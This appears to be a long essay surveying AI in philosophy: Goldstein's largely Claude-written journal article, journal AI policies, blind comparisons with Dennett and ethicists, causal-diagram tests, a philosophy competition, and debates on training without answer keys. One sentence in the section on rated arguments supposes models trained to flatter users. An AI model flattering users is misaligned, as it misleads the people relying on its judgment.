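Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will stay limited to proving theorems. Schneier and his co-author expect AI systems to build theory eventually, and guess that it will be sooner rather than later. They see no reason for current models' mathematical abilities to stop where they are, since nobody designed the models specifically to have them. This is a good reason not to treat the present limit as permanent, but it gives little idea of when the limit will move. Schneier and his co-author admit they do not know whether it will take months or decades.

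Kontorovich described a more direct test of this, which he credits to Peter Sarnak. AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind system, learned to play chess from the rules, without studying human games. A "MathZero" would similarly start with a proof assistant that contained the rules of logic but no library of human mathematics. The question is whether it would ever discover a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The known proof depends on concepts that people invented over centuries. To succeed, MathZero would have to invent those concepts or others that served the same purpose.

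## Philosophy written by AI: published work, blind comparisons and competitions

Software cannot confirm a philosophical thesis the way Lean confirms a theorem, so the evidence about AI in philosophy consists of people's judgments: editors accept a paper, readers rate answers without knowing who wrote them, or a panel picks the best essay. There is much less evidence than in mathematics, and philosophers have argued most about one journal article from the summer of 2026.

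### The article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, one of the most prestigious journals of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. The only listed author is Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong, who explained his method on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student.

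Goldstein supplied the thesis and focused the topic. He also developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors, edited some of Claude's prose and approved the drafts. Claude did the rest. Claude worked less autonomously than the system in the invented paper on the forgotten promise, where the system supplied the main idea. The article shows that a current model can write most of a publishable philosophy paper under an expert's direction, but it doesn't show that the model could have found a thesis worth defending or caught all its own mistakes.

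The need for corrections matters more in philosophy than in mathematics. An amateur like Liam Price could get a correct proof from ChatGPT and leave specialists to verify it. If a philosopher fails to notice that a model's argument is bad, only the referees can still catch it, and they may disagree.

Goldstein mentioned Claude in the acknowledgments and included a report on how he had worked with it. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, writes that the editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, said Claude was not listed as an author because the publisher, Wiley, does not allow AI systems to be authors. Svensson, a doctoral student in Stockholm, describes the article as written entirely by Claude, which overstates Claude's contribution if Goldstein's account is accurate.

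The acceptance of Goldstein's article was not a blind test, because the editors knew how he had produced it. Both he and Brennan called it an experiment, and an editor who wants to run an experiment has a reason to publish that is unrelated to quality. The journal may well have applied its usual standard, but the acceptance of an anonymous submission that nobody suspected was AI-generated would have been better evidence. This is also a single success, with no count of the AI-generated papers that were rejected. In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), David Strohmaier, who works on both AI and philosophy at Cambridge, writes that journals receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality, but predicts that AI systems will nevertheless drive much of the field's research.

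By 22 September, Goldstein's account had drawn more than 340 comments, some furious and some delighted. Many critics found the article wordy, complicated and clumsily written. Svensson replies that this problem is not new in philosophy. She is right, and a badly written article can still contain a good argument. But bad prose makes an argument harder to assess, and here it suggests that Goldstein's editing left much of the model's style in place.

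The discussion soon moved from the article to the purpose of philosophy. Goldstein says he wants to discover new and important truths, and thinks good use of AI leads to more of them. Some commenters agreed. Others were angry enough to talk of leaving their jobs and writing slowly in the woods with pen and paper. Neither reaction is much evidence of whether the article contains such a truth. It would be better evidence if specialists on its topic used its argument or tried to refute it in later papers.

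In the same month as the article, the journal decided not to repeat the experiment, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, which gives the policy that Seth Lazar, an associate editor, posted online. According to the policy, journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and there are many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to identify talent.

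This reason applies even if the article is good, and it becomes stronger as AI systems improve, because a good paper then reveals less about the person whose name is on it. So the ban is evidence about the role of journals in academic careers, not about the quality of what Claude wrote.

### Other journals and undisclosed use

The journal *Ethics* had adopted a similar rule in December 2025. It refuses submissions that an AI system has written or co-written, because such systems cannot take responsibility. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, it also requires authors to disclose any AI-generated text and how they used it. The policy covers ideas as well, so an author who asks a model for objections to a thesis and presents them as original commits plagiarism. The philosopher in the promise case would have to say where his distinction came from, even if he had written every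 word of the paper himself.

The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* has taken the opposite approach. One of its editors writes in Delo's *Strokovna revija* that the journal now receives papers written mostly or entirely by language models, and that the editors have begun to use Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. He asks why they should reject a paper if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the journal's standards.

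Some referee reports also come from AI systems without the editors' approval. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) lists AI-written reports alongside AI-written articles and floods of submissions. AI-written reports weaken publication as evidence, because the referees' judgment is the main check on a philosophy paper. If a model drafted both the paper and a favourable report on it, the acceptance would show less about what human experts thought.

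Disclosures alone are not enough to count AI-written philosophy. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, explains how even honest authors can understate their use of AI. An author may not know what counts as "substantial" assistance. She may remember her months of revision more clearly than the early AI conversation that shaped the paper. She may also compare herself with someone who accepts every suggestion and conclude that her own use was slight. A vague note that she consulted AI tools then meets the journal's requirement but gives readers little information.

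Disclosing AI use is permanent and can immediately damage a paper's reception, so Loi expects the most underreporting in the most important work. He presents this as a conjecture about incentives, not a measurement. His own paper is an exception that doesn't refute the general trend, since he discloses that language models drafted candidate passages, which he accepted or overruled. He archived the records so that others could follow the process.

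Loi also thinks that AI-assisted argument leaves no trace for a referee to find. Detectors such as Pangram can sometimes identify prose that a model wrote, but they cannot identify an argument that an author took from a model and put into her own words.

### Dennett and the imitation of Dennett

Blind comparisons avoid some of these problems because the judges do not know which texts came from a machine. The best-known one in philosophy used GPT-3, a model from 2020. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser reported it in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They gave GPT-3 further training on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. One question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs.

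The researchers collected four answers from the model to each question, without picking the best ones. Readers saw these four along with Dennett's answer and tried to identify his. Someone who guessed at random would be right 20% of the time.

| Readers | Number | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | about 48% |
| ordinary research participants | 98 | about 24% |

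The experts chose correctly 51% of the time, but the researchers had expected 80%. If each expert either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed among all five, they recognised it only about 39% of the time. On two of the ten questions, the experts picked one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. The ordinary participants had the slightly different task of picking the answer written by a human philosopher, and they hardly did better than guessing.

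*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, is too generous to GPT-3 when it interprets work of this kind as a sign that the model could write texts "comparable" to those of professional philosophers. The experts still did much better than chance, and they were judging short answers rather than papers. In a short answer, a philosopher has little room to build an argument and a model is less likely to lose track of one.

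### Moral advice and the ratings of philosophers

In later studies, readers judged which answers were better as well as which came from a person. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), had 299 American adults rate short moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4. Without knowing the source, participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked them to identify the source, they did better than chance, so GPT-4 failed to pass as a person. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's evaluations by their quality.

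Danica Dillion and colleagues chose a more demanding comparison in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). They used dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column in *The New York Times* by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The study measures how expert the advice seemed to members of the public, and its source was a newspaper column rather than philosophical research.

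One small study asked people trained in philosophy instead. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025, interviewing them every year and having them assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions. In the interviews, the participants moved from resisting AI to accepting it as an instrument, and then to a more principled criticism that it lacks understanding, a body and responsibility for what it produces. In the blind assessments, however, they credited AI answers with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers.

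In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, Weinberg (2026) considers the cynical explanation that the philosophers kept raising their standards as the models improved. The researchers' kinder explanation is that the study led participants to think harder about which parts of philosophy are essentially human. Weinberg suspects that both explanations are partly right.

The interviews and the ratings do not necessarily conflict. A philosopher can, without contradiction, find an answer original and deny that the system understood it. But a philosopher who insisted that AI cannot produce an original answer, and then called one of its answers original without knowing the source, would be inconsistent. Either way, 16 people are too few to show how common this pattern is among philosophers.

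### Why imitation and preference are not contributions

The Dennett study measured how well a model could imitate a philosopher whose views were already published, so even a perfect imitation would have added nothing to what philosophers knew. A paper could also contain an important new argument in prose that every reader recognises as a machine's. How well a text passes for a philosopher's and how much it contributes to philosophy therefore have to be tested separately.

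Preference is a poor guide for a different reason. Suppose readers compare two answers to the question about the forgotten promise, one that explains the familiar considerations clearly and kindly, and another that awkwardly introduces the distinction from the invented paper. Most readers might prefer the first, and it might be better advice for someone who made such a promise. But if the distinction is new and withstands scrutiny, only the second answer contributes to philosophy. Readers need to know what other philosophers have written to recognize that contribution, and a survey of the general public does not test for this knowledge.

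*Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on a prediction market, proposes a test that comes closer to measuring a contribution because it compares AI-generated ideas with ideas that philosophers already take seriously. Three judges with some philosophical education would each read four short summaries and rank them by how impressive they were. Three of the summaries would present ideas from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a standard reference work, that the judge did not already know, and the fourth would present an idea from an AI system.

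The comparison is a good one, but three is a very small number of judges. If the AI ideas were as impressive as the others, each judge would have a 25% chance of ranking one first, and there would be a 58% chance that at least one of the three did. The organiser would also choose the AI ideas most likely to succeed, so a good result would show that a model can sometimes produce an impressive idea when a person picks it out from the rest. It would not show whether the idea was new, because a judge who doesn't know the relevant literature could easily mistake an old idea for an original one.

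### A test on causal diagrams

Philosophers agree more about particular cases than about general theories, which makes some philosophical tasks easier to score. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Louis Vervoort and Vitaly Nikolaev tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on neuron diagrams, simple networks that philosophers use to study causation and that David Lewis popularized. Each neuron either fires or doesn't, and it can make another neuron fire or prevent it from firing.

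A standard example has five neurons. A and C both fire. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. A would make B fire, and B would make E fire, but C stops B from firing. The question is what caused E to fire. The table shows what actually happens and what would happen if one neuron failed.

| | C | A | D | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In fact | fires | fires | fires | blocked | fires |
| If C failed | – | fires | – | fires | fires |
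| If A failed | fires | – | fires | – | fires |
| If D failed | fires | fires | – | blocked | – |

Nearly everyone judges that C caused E to fire and that A was only a backup. But E would have fired without C, because A and B would have taken over. A natural definition of a cause, as something without which the effect would not have happened, therefore wrongly implies that C did not cause E. It also fails to distinguish C from A.

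In 1973 Lewis proposed a repair that uses chains of dependence. D would not have fired without C, and E would not have fired without D, since C was still blocking B. So C is a cause of E by way of D. There is no such chain from A, because every other neuron would have behaved the same without it. The repair works for the diagram but has trouble with other examples. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. She would not have ducked without the boulder, and she would have died if she had not ducked. The chain makes the boulder a cause of her survival, which most people find absurd.

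Vervoort and Nikolaev report that the chatbots correctly identified causes even in cases that philosophers dispute. They also propose a definition of a cause in these diagrams, which they say works for more cases than earlier definitions, and use it to assess the answers. Hardly anyone would question the answer key in the five-neuron example, but in a disputed case, a philosopher who rejects their definition could mark an answer wrong that they count as correct. Scores on disputed cases therefore measure how far a model agrees with their definition, which may or may not be right.

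The best-known diagrams also appear in decades of philosophical writing, so a model may have learned the usual verdicts from its training text. New diagrams would test reasoning better, but even a perfect score on them would only show skill in judging cases. Judging cases is only part of philosophical work, and in this study humans chose the question and proposed the definition.

Vervoort has since written a book arguing for a larger role for AI. Laas summarises its method in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*. The method is to set aside the grand questions for smaller ones about causation and free will, map the existing solutions, and then find a coherent theory that solves as many related problems as possible. An example is an account of causation that fits science and still allows people to be responsible for their choices. Vervoort thinks language models already do the mapping very well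 and predicts that they will do more and more of the theorising, but his own test is so far evidence of a narrower ability than either.

### How philosophers use AI

Philosophers' reports of using language models have become more varied as the models have improved. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers, who did not find the models useful for critical thinking. They complained that the models had no stable memory or beliefs and showed no initiative.

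Later models impressed some philosophers. Rebecca Lowe wrote enthusiastically about discussing philosophy with a new version of ChatGPT and claimed that it could easily earn a PhD on any philosophical topic. A blog post, *Doctor gpt*, calls the claim ridiculous but notes that many philosophers were using such models in their daily research. The post also complains, fairly, that people in these debates answer every criticism of a model by pointing to a newer one. But a philosopher's bad experience in 2024 is also weak evidence about a model from 2026.

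Philosophers disagree even about using AI to search the literature, which is its least controversial use in many fields. In February 2026, two philosophers released PhilLit, a tool that finds and summarises philosophical writing. Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026) says it is needed because general chatbots can draw on odd or imaginary sources, and because a scientific search tool the site's editor tried had little access to philosophy.

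Kelly Truelove then had ChatGPT predict how philosophers would react to PhilLit, and compared the prediction with the actual comments. ChatGPT predicted cautious interest and worries about accuracy, but many commenters instead argued about whether someone who delegates the reading is still doing philosophy.

Some philosophers who commented on Truelove's experiment described their own use of AI. In the comments below Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI*, Eric Steinhart describes reading half a dozen papers by a physicist without being able to tell established science from speculation. GPT-5 separated the two, and he checked its answer against the papers. Daniel Weltman wrote that, apart from computer code, he had never read any AI output that was much better than a waste of his time. The two accounts are compatible, since Steinhart wanted to understand another field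 and could check the answer. Neither reports getting a new philosophical idea from a model, and blog commenters are not a representative sample of the profession.

Other philosophers use models to find objections and revise their drafts. Loi describes scholars who test their arguments against a model and refine the wording over hundreds of exchanges. Kaufman (2026) criticises colleagues who excuse this by comparing it to spell-checking. A model that invents a strong objection has done more than a spelling checker, and the policy at *Ethics* treats these two uses very differently.

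A model is useful as a critic only if it can tell good arguments from bad ones. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) compares models on this task. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, with GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 ahead of Claude Opus 3. Newer models could have done worse if companies had trained them to flatter users or to avoid questioning widely accepted ideas. The comparison covers only how well models judge arguments, which may improve faster or slower than how well they write them.

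Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros want to go beyond assistance of this kind. Their prototype, Pensatura, divides a philosophical question into tasks for AI systems, which look for sources, develop arguments and examine objections. Clay (2026) writes in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* that the system records each argument's premises and how they are meant to support the conclusion. Both the premises and the claimed support can then be challenged in later inquiries. The record also keeps an author's original argument separate from any improved version.

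Pensatura uses Lean to check arguments that someone has formalised, and it includes tools for estimating probabilities. For now it covers only philosophical questions about AI research. Lean will help less in philosophy than in mathematics, because philosophers often disagree about an argument's premises rather than its logic. A lasting record of objections to those premises would probably be more valuable. Pensatura is a prototype, and this account of it comes from its makers. Independent judges still need to assess its output.

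### The AI Philosophy Competition

In the first AI Philosophy Competition, such judges will assess essays produced by a range of systems and methods. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised it, with funding from Forethought Research. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, though the rules allowed some human guidance. Entrants also had to explain their method in a report. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

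The competition should give a good idea of the best philosophy that people can get from current systems, because entrants have a reason to try hard and the judges are accomplished philosophers who can recognise an old argument in new words. The reports on method could be as informative as the essays, since they may show whether the winners relied on a detailed thesis from a human, on many rounds of automated criticism, or on little more than a good prompt. Only essays produced in the last two ways could count as autonomous work.

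A first prize will not show how good the winning essay is, because some essay has to win. The judges' comments will matter more than their ranking, especially if they say whether they would accept the essay at a good journal or change their own papers because of it. The judges also know that AI wrote most of every entry, which may make some lenient and others harsh. If the organisers had mixed in unpublished essays by philosophers, without labels, the judges could have compared the AI essays with them directly.

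The results will also depend on how entrants chose what to submit. Suppose one in 100 essays from a system is excellent. An entrant who generates 300 essays can expect about three excellent ones, and if she can recognise them, she could submit only those. The judges would then see only excellent essays, although the system's usual output was poor and a human had done the hard work of selection. To estimate how often the system succeeds, the judges would need to know about the 297 essays she didn't submit.

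## Arguments about whether AI can do philosophy

Philosophers who argue about AI often treat three questions as one: whether an AI system can produce good philosophy, whether anyone could tell that it had, and whether the result would be worth having. The answers could easily differ. Specialists might wrongly reject a sound argument from an AI system, or accept one that a philosopher would have gained more from working out herself.

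Gettier's 1963 paper is a good test case because nearly all philosophers agree that it was important. Suppose a developer had trained a language model only on text from before that year, and the model had then produced the case of Smith, who justifiably believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, but whose belief is true only by luck. Nobody has run this experiment, but imagining it helps to show which question each argument addresses.

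### The argument from missing checks

The main reason for expecting AI to do worse at philosophy than at mathematics concerns training:

1. Models became very good at mathematics and programming by training on tasks that software can score.
2. Software cannot score most philosophical work, because philosophers do not agree on the answers.
3. A second model is a poor replacement for such software, because models judge informal writing only about as well as they produce it.
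4. So the training that worked for mathematics will probably not make models equally good at philosophy.

A mathematician who works in AI made this argument in the comments on Daniel Kaufman's August 2026 blog post, *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*. The mathematician could not think of a way to adapt the training to philosophy, but was reluctant to say that nobody would, because models had already done far more than once seemed possible.

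Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, had worried about AI's philosophical ability for years. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2023), he describes how his interests moved from science to probability, then to decision theory, and finally to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophers do and how they should do it. He wanted a theory of good philosophical reasoning so that developers could build AI that improves on human philosophy and that people would have reason to trust. He had made little progress alone and knew of almost nobody else who was trying. He reports that, of four people he had talked to about AI safety, one expected an early AGI to upload human minds and leave the philosophical questions to them, and another was confident of having a solution but too busy to publish it.

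Dai doubts that human graders could replace software, because people do a lot of bad philosophy and often fail to recognise good philosophy. His evidence comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box, but only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. But the money is already in place, so someone who takes both boxes always gets $1,000 more than the closed box alone would have given her. Many professional philosophers would take both, and Dai counts this against their judgment.

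His evidence will not persuade anyone who would take both boxes, because philosophers disagree about the right answer to Newcomb's problem. The example still illustrates a difficulty for developers, since rewarding a model for either answer would train it to side with one group of philosophers.

One commenter on Dai's essay suggested that philosophy consists of the subjects in which people have not agreed on clear criteria of success. If so, the claim that philosophy lacks checks is true almost by definition. But a subject can stop counting as philosophy once people agree on such criteria, and an AI system could contribute to philosophy by finding a criterion that people come to accept.

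### Where the argument is weaker

Some philosophical work already has methods for checking its results. Another commenter on Kaufman's post pointed out that logic and parts of metaphysics and the philosophy of science are about proving things. Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, expect AI to contribute to decision theory and confirmation theory, which studies how evidence supports hypotheses. Training in mathematics should help directly in these areas, since they include proving theorems, such as those about rational choice.

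Newcomb's problem shows the limits of this help. Software can verify that a person should take one box if she ought to maximise her average winnings given her choice, and that she should take both if she ought to do whatever leaves her better off given what is already in the boxes. It cannot verify which rule a rational person follows. The argument from missing checks therefore applies mainly to choosing premises, and much less to working out what follows from them.

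Spotting bad arguments lies in between. Philosophers agree about many errors, such as a word changing meaning between two premises, so a developer could collect fairly reliable verdicts for training. On the dataset of rated conceptual arguments, newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company. If this improvement came from training on mathematics and programming, some of the skill carried over to a subject without automatic checks. But the newer models may also have learned from more text or better human feedback, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

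The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, replies that people know many things they cannot check, such as that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. The blogger also argues that evolution selected people for reproduction and produced the ability to do philosophy as a by-product, while developers could aim at that ability more directly. The blogger estimates a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, but does not say when. The blogger ranks current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates.

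The comparison with people shows that knowledge doesn't require an automatic check. It shows less about models, because they learned from human writing and their sensible answers may come from the human judgment in it. A model could become as good as a competent philosopher by learning from competent philosophers. The lack of an automatic check matters most if the model is to do much better than that, because it would need a reward that separates better arguments from ones that graders merely like.

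Connor Leahy, in his reply to Dai, was more pessimistic about human philosophy. He thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and he expected to learn more philosophy from the company he was building than from thinking in isolation. Dai asked for examples of philosophical questions that anyone had clarified this way, and Leahy mostly cited his own experience, including what he had learned about his values. If he is right, a lack of feedback holds back all philosophy, and AI is at no special disadvantage.

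The record so far fits the argument that a lack of checks holds AI back in philosophy, since AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems and have no comparable success in philosophy. But companies also have more reason to work on mathematics, because success there is easier to prove and advertise. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, a podcast with Dai, discusses whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence must fall dangerously far behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Dai considers it very risky to assume that language models will become good philosophers by default.

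### Training without an answer key

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways around the missing checks. In the first, philosophers grade the quality of models' reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers train the models to earn better grades. The improved models then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that.

This plan works only if recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Many readers can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to write like him. But Dai thinks people often fail to recognise good philosophy, and the mathematician in the comments thinks that judging is no easier than producing for models. Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought also doubts that repeated self-evaluation works well enough, according to Forethought's summary of another podcast. Mistakes could also build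 up. If each round had a 5% chance of introducing a fault that later graders could not see, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such fault after ten rounds.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for conclusions that several different models reach. Their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached the conclusions independently, but models that learned from much the same text could also agree because they share a mistake.

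The other plan, from Carl Shulman, avoids grading philosophy. Developers would build several very capable systems that reason in different ways, such as one that relies on intuitions about particular cases and another that favors simple theories. They would test the systems on questions with known answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then use the most accurate one for philosophy.

However, a habit that succeeds in science may fail in philosophy. Physicists have often done well to give up a strong intuition, such as that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, in favour of a simple theory. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief is also simple, so a system that had learned to distrust intuitions might keep it and conclude that Smith does know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this kind of risk in ethics,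 where good reasoning may not lead to the right view without the right starting intuitions.

The imagined model from before 1963 would probably not have needed either plan to find Gettier's counterexample. Philosophers had already stated the definition, and in 1948 Bertrand Russell had described a man who reads the right time from a stopped clock and so has a true belief that is not knowledge. The model would have had to change the case so that the man's belief was justified, then use it as a counterexample to the definition. This is a fairly small search, and ordinary writing contains many examples of when people say that somebody knows something. Finding the correct definition would be much harder. Philosophers have proposed many replacements since 1963 without agreeing on one, so a developer could not reward a model for getting it right.

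### Human authorship as evidence

A philosopher can read Gettier's three pages and see the problem within minutes. Most papers take far longer to assess, and readers have to decide which ones deserve the time. Eric Schwitzgebel, who worked on the Dennett study, thinks that it helps to know who wrote them. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his argument at length, and it runs roughly as follows:

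1. Readers lack the time and expertise to judge every text purely on its merits.
2. Experts choose their words with a sensitivity to the subject that they may not notice themselves, and language models currently do this less well.
3. An expert who only approves a model's draft tends to let approximate words pass.
4. So the fact that an expert wrote a text is evidence that it deserves attention, and journals have a reason to reject texts that a model wrote.

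Schwitzgebel agrees that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who produced it. He is addressing which arguments to read, and how far to trust them, before anyone has established that they are sound. He doesn't object to every use of language models in philosophical writing.

An exchange below Kaufman's post illustrates the difference. A reader reported that Pangram, an AI-text detector, had classified one long comment as entirely AI-generated. The commenter replied, correctly, that this was a label, not an argument, and did not show any of his sentences to be false. The classification, if accurate, was still relevant to other readers deciding whether to work through the comment.

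One commenter at Daily Nous asked Claude to continue a half-written paper. When a passage was hard to follow, the commenter had no confidence that it made sense or that the effort of understanding it would be worthwhile. They had nearly always assumed the effort would be worthwhile with human authors. Patrick Lin gives a more practical reason for reading less AI-assisted writing, which is that people who use AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them.

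Dale E. Miller objects that peer review already supplies the evidence Schwitzgebel wants. Miller grants that human authorship may be a useful sign of quality in an unpublished paper he finds online, but says publication in *Ethics* is such good evidence of quality that the author hardly matters. Another commenter replies that papers vary greatly even in the best journals, and that authors have usually thought about their topic much more than referees have.

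How much authorship still matters after review depends on how good the referees are. Suppose that 20% of papers by human experts are worth reading, but only 5% of papers by AI systems are. Suppose that referees accept 80% of the papers worth reading, and that lenient referees also accept 5% of the others, while strict referees accept only 0.5%. The table gives the chance that a paper is worth reading under these invented figures.

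| | By a human expert | By an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 20% | 5% |
| Accepted by lenient referees | 80% | 46% |
| Accepted by strict referees | 98% | 89% |

After strict review, an accepted paper is very likely to be worth reading whether a human or an AI wrote it, which supports Miller's objection. After lenient review, authorship still matters a great deal, because an accepted AI paper is more likely than not to be a waste of time. Authorship also helps an editor with more submissions than referees decide which papers to send out, because no referee has judged them yet. Where referees are strict, Schwitzgebel's argument for a journal policy is therefore stronger than his argument about how people should treat published papers.

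The argument also depends on AI papers being worse on average. Schwitzgebel writes that "Human experts think differently and better than LLMs", and one commenter disputed both claims. If AI papers became worth reading as often as those of human experts, the top row of the table would show no difference, and an editor could infer nothing about a paper's quality from knowing whether a human or an AI wrote it.

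A policy of accepting only human-written papers would also be hard to enforce. Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about expert word choice, but points out that nobody has a public method for verifying that a person wrote a text. Editors can usually trace plagiarism to its source. With AI, they would have to rely on authors' promises and their own suspicions, and both favour people they already trust. Matthew Braham shared an online test in which people try to tell AI-written hotel reviews from human ones. His colleagues got between 53% and 66% right, though short and formulaic reviews are harder to judge than philosophy papers. Authors also rarely disclose their use of AI. One commenter cites a study in which only 76 of 75,000 academic papers did. Jessie Ewesmont replies that editors can still reject the clear cases, and that a published rule will discourage some people from submitting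 AI-written papers.

Readers could quickly check the case in the model's version of Gettier's paper against their own judgment, so the lack of a human author would hardly matter. It would matter much more for a new 60-page theory of knowledge from the same model, because readers would need days to assess it and would have little reason to start without a known author.

### The case that AI would speed up progress

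Whether good AI philosophy is worth having depends on what philosophy is for. Clay and Ontiveros think that one of its purposes is to find truths and spread them among philosophers. Their argument concerns tools that people use, and they set aside systems that might count as philosophers themselves:

1. AI tools would make philosophers much better at their main tasks, including finding errors, alternatives and relevant literature.
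2. Philosophers who do these tasks better are more likely to learn philosophical truths, or at least to get closer to them.
3. Philosophy progresses when philosophers do this.
4. So philosophy would probably progress much more with such tools than without them.

They compare the likely effect of AI tools on philosophy to that of writing. If every book, article and notebook vanished overnight, philosophers could no longer draw on what earlier thinkers had worked out. The simplest tools they have in mind recommend or summarise papers. Others would relate positions in different parts of philosophy, or answer as Philippa Foot or a Platonist might. The most ambitious would store thousands of propositions and work out which sets of them are consistent.

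The argument from missing checks is weaker against tools of this kind, because philosophers would assess the output. A tool that suggests ten objections is useful even if only two are good, as long as its user can tell which two. Clay and Ontiveros imagine a shared reasoning system where philosophers would submit premises and rules of inference, as they now submit papers, and others would review the submissions before adding them.

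It is less clear that better tools would lead philosophers to more truths. A tool that can find arguments for a true thesis can also find them for a false one, and a philosopher who wants to defend her view may ask only for arguments that support it. Clay and Ontiveros hope that tools that connect philosophers will lead more of them to agree for the right reasons, but philosophers could also come to agree just because they all use the same tool.

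The paper, revised in 2023, predicts that tools for recommending, summarising and relating ideas would probably be useful within a decade. PhilLit and general chatbots already do some of this work for some philosophers. Nobody has measured whether these tools have sped up progress in the field.

Clay and Ontiveros also conclude that philosophers ought to put significant effort into developing, studying and using such tools. They think other duties can outweigh this one, and that the profession shares it, so not every philosopher has to take part. A commenter on Kaufman's post suggests a reason some might not: even if philosophy aims at truths, a philosopher may gain something from working an idea out, alone or with colleagues, that is worth more than the time a model would save. The signatories of the Fields medallists' letter made a similar point about mathematics.

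### The case that philosophy is a human activity

Kaufman rejects the idea that philosophers are collecting truths. He had noticed colleagues defending the use of AI by asking whether anyone would care how a cure for cancer was discovered. His argument against them has five steps:

1. Philosophers have disagreed credibly about every significant question for thousands of years, and theories return after others have supposedly refuted them.
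2. So philosophers will never build up a body of agreed truths, and the value of their subject must lie elsewhere.
3. It lies in the distinctive voices of individual people and in their discussions with one another, which makes philosophy more like literature than like science.
4. A language model has no feelings, perceptions or life of its own to draw on, and a philosopher alone with a chatbot is not in discussion with anyone.
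5. So AI cannot supply what makes philosophy valuable.

The philosopher David Wallace replied that the long record of disagreement is a selection effect. Philosophers once asked whether matter consists of atoms, what motion is, and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. People have made enormous progress on these questions, which now mostly belong to the sciences, so a list of the questions that remain in philosophy leaves out the settled ones. Wallace also counts the rejection of slavery as a lasting contribution to moral knowledge. One reply warned that a moral consensus can collapse, but it did not address his scientific examples.

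Kaufman gave functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of, as an example of a returning theory. He wrote that it had been "a dead letter" until enthusiasm for AI revived it. Other commenters disputed this example too, pointing out that philosophers had never stopped working on functionalism and that it was the most popular view in a survey of the profession. Kaufman later weakened his claim, saying that it had been on its way out.

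A. B. Jimenez-Cordero accepts that philosophers may never agree on which theories are true, but argues that they still accumulate results about which arguments fail. Behaviourism, for example, identifies pain with a tendency to do things like wince or cry out. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Philosophers who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that a behaviourist must answer this objection. Jimenez-Cordero thinks that much philosophical work consists of testing views against objections and looking for variants that survive. He expects AI to excel at this work because the main difficulty is the number of combinations.

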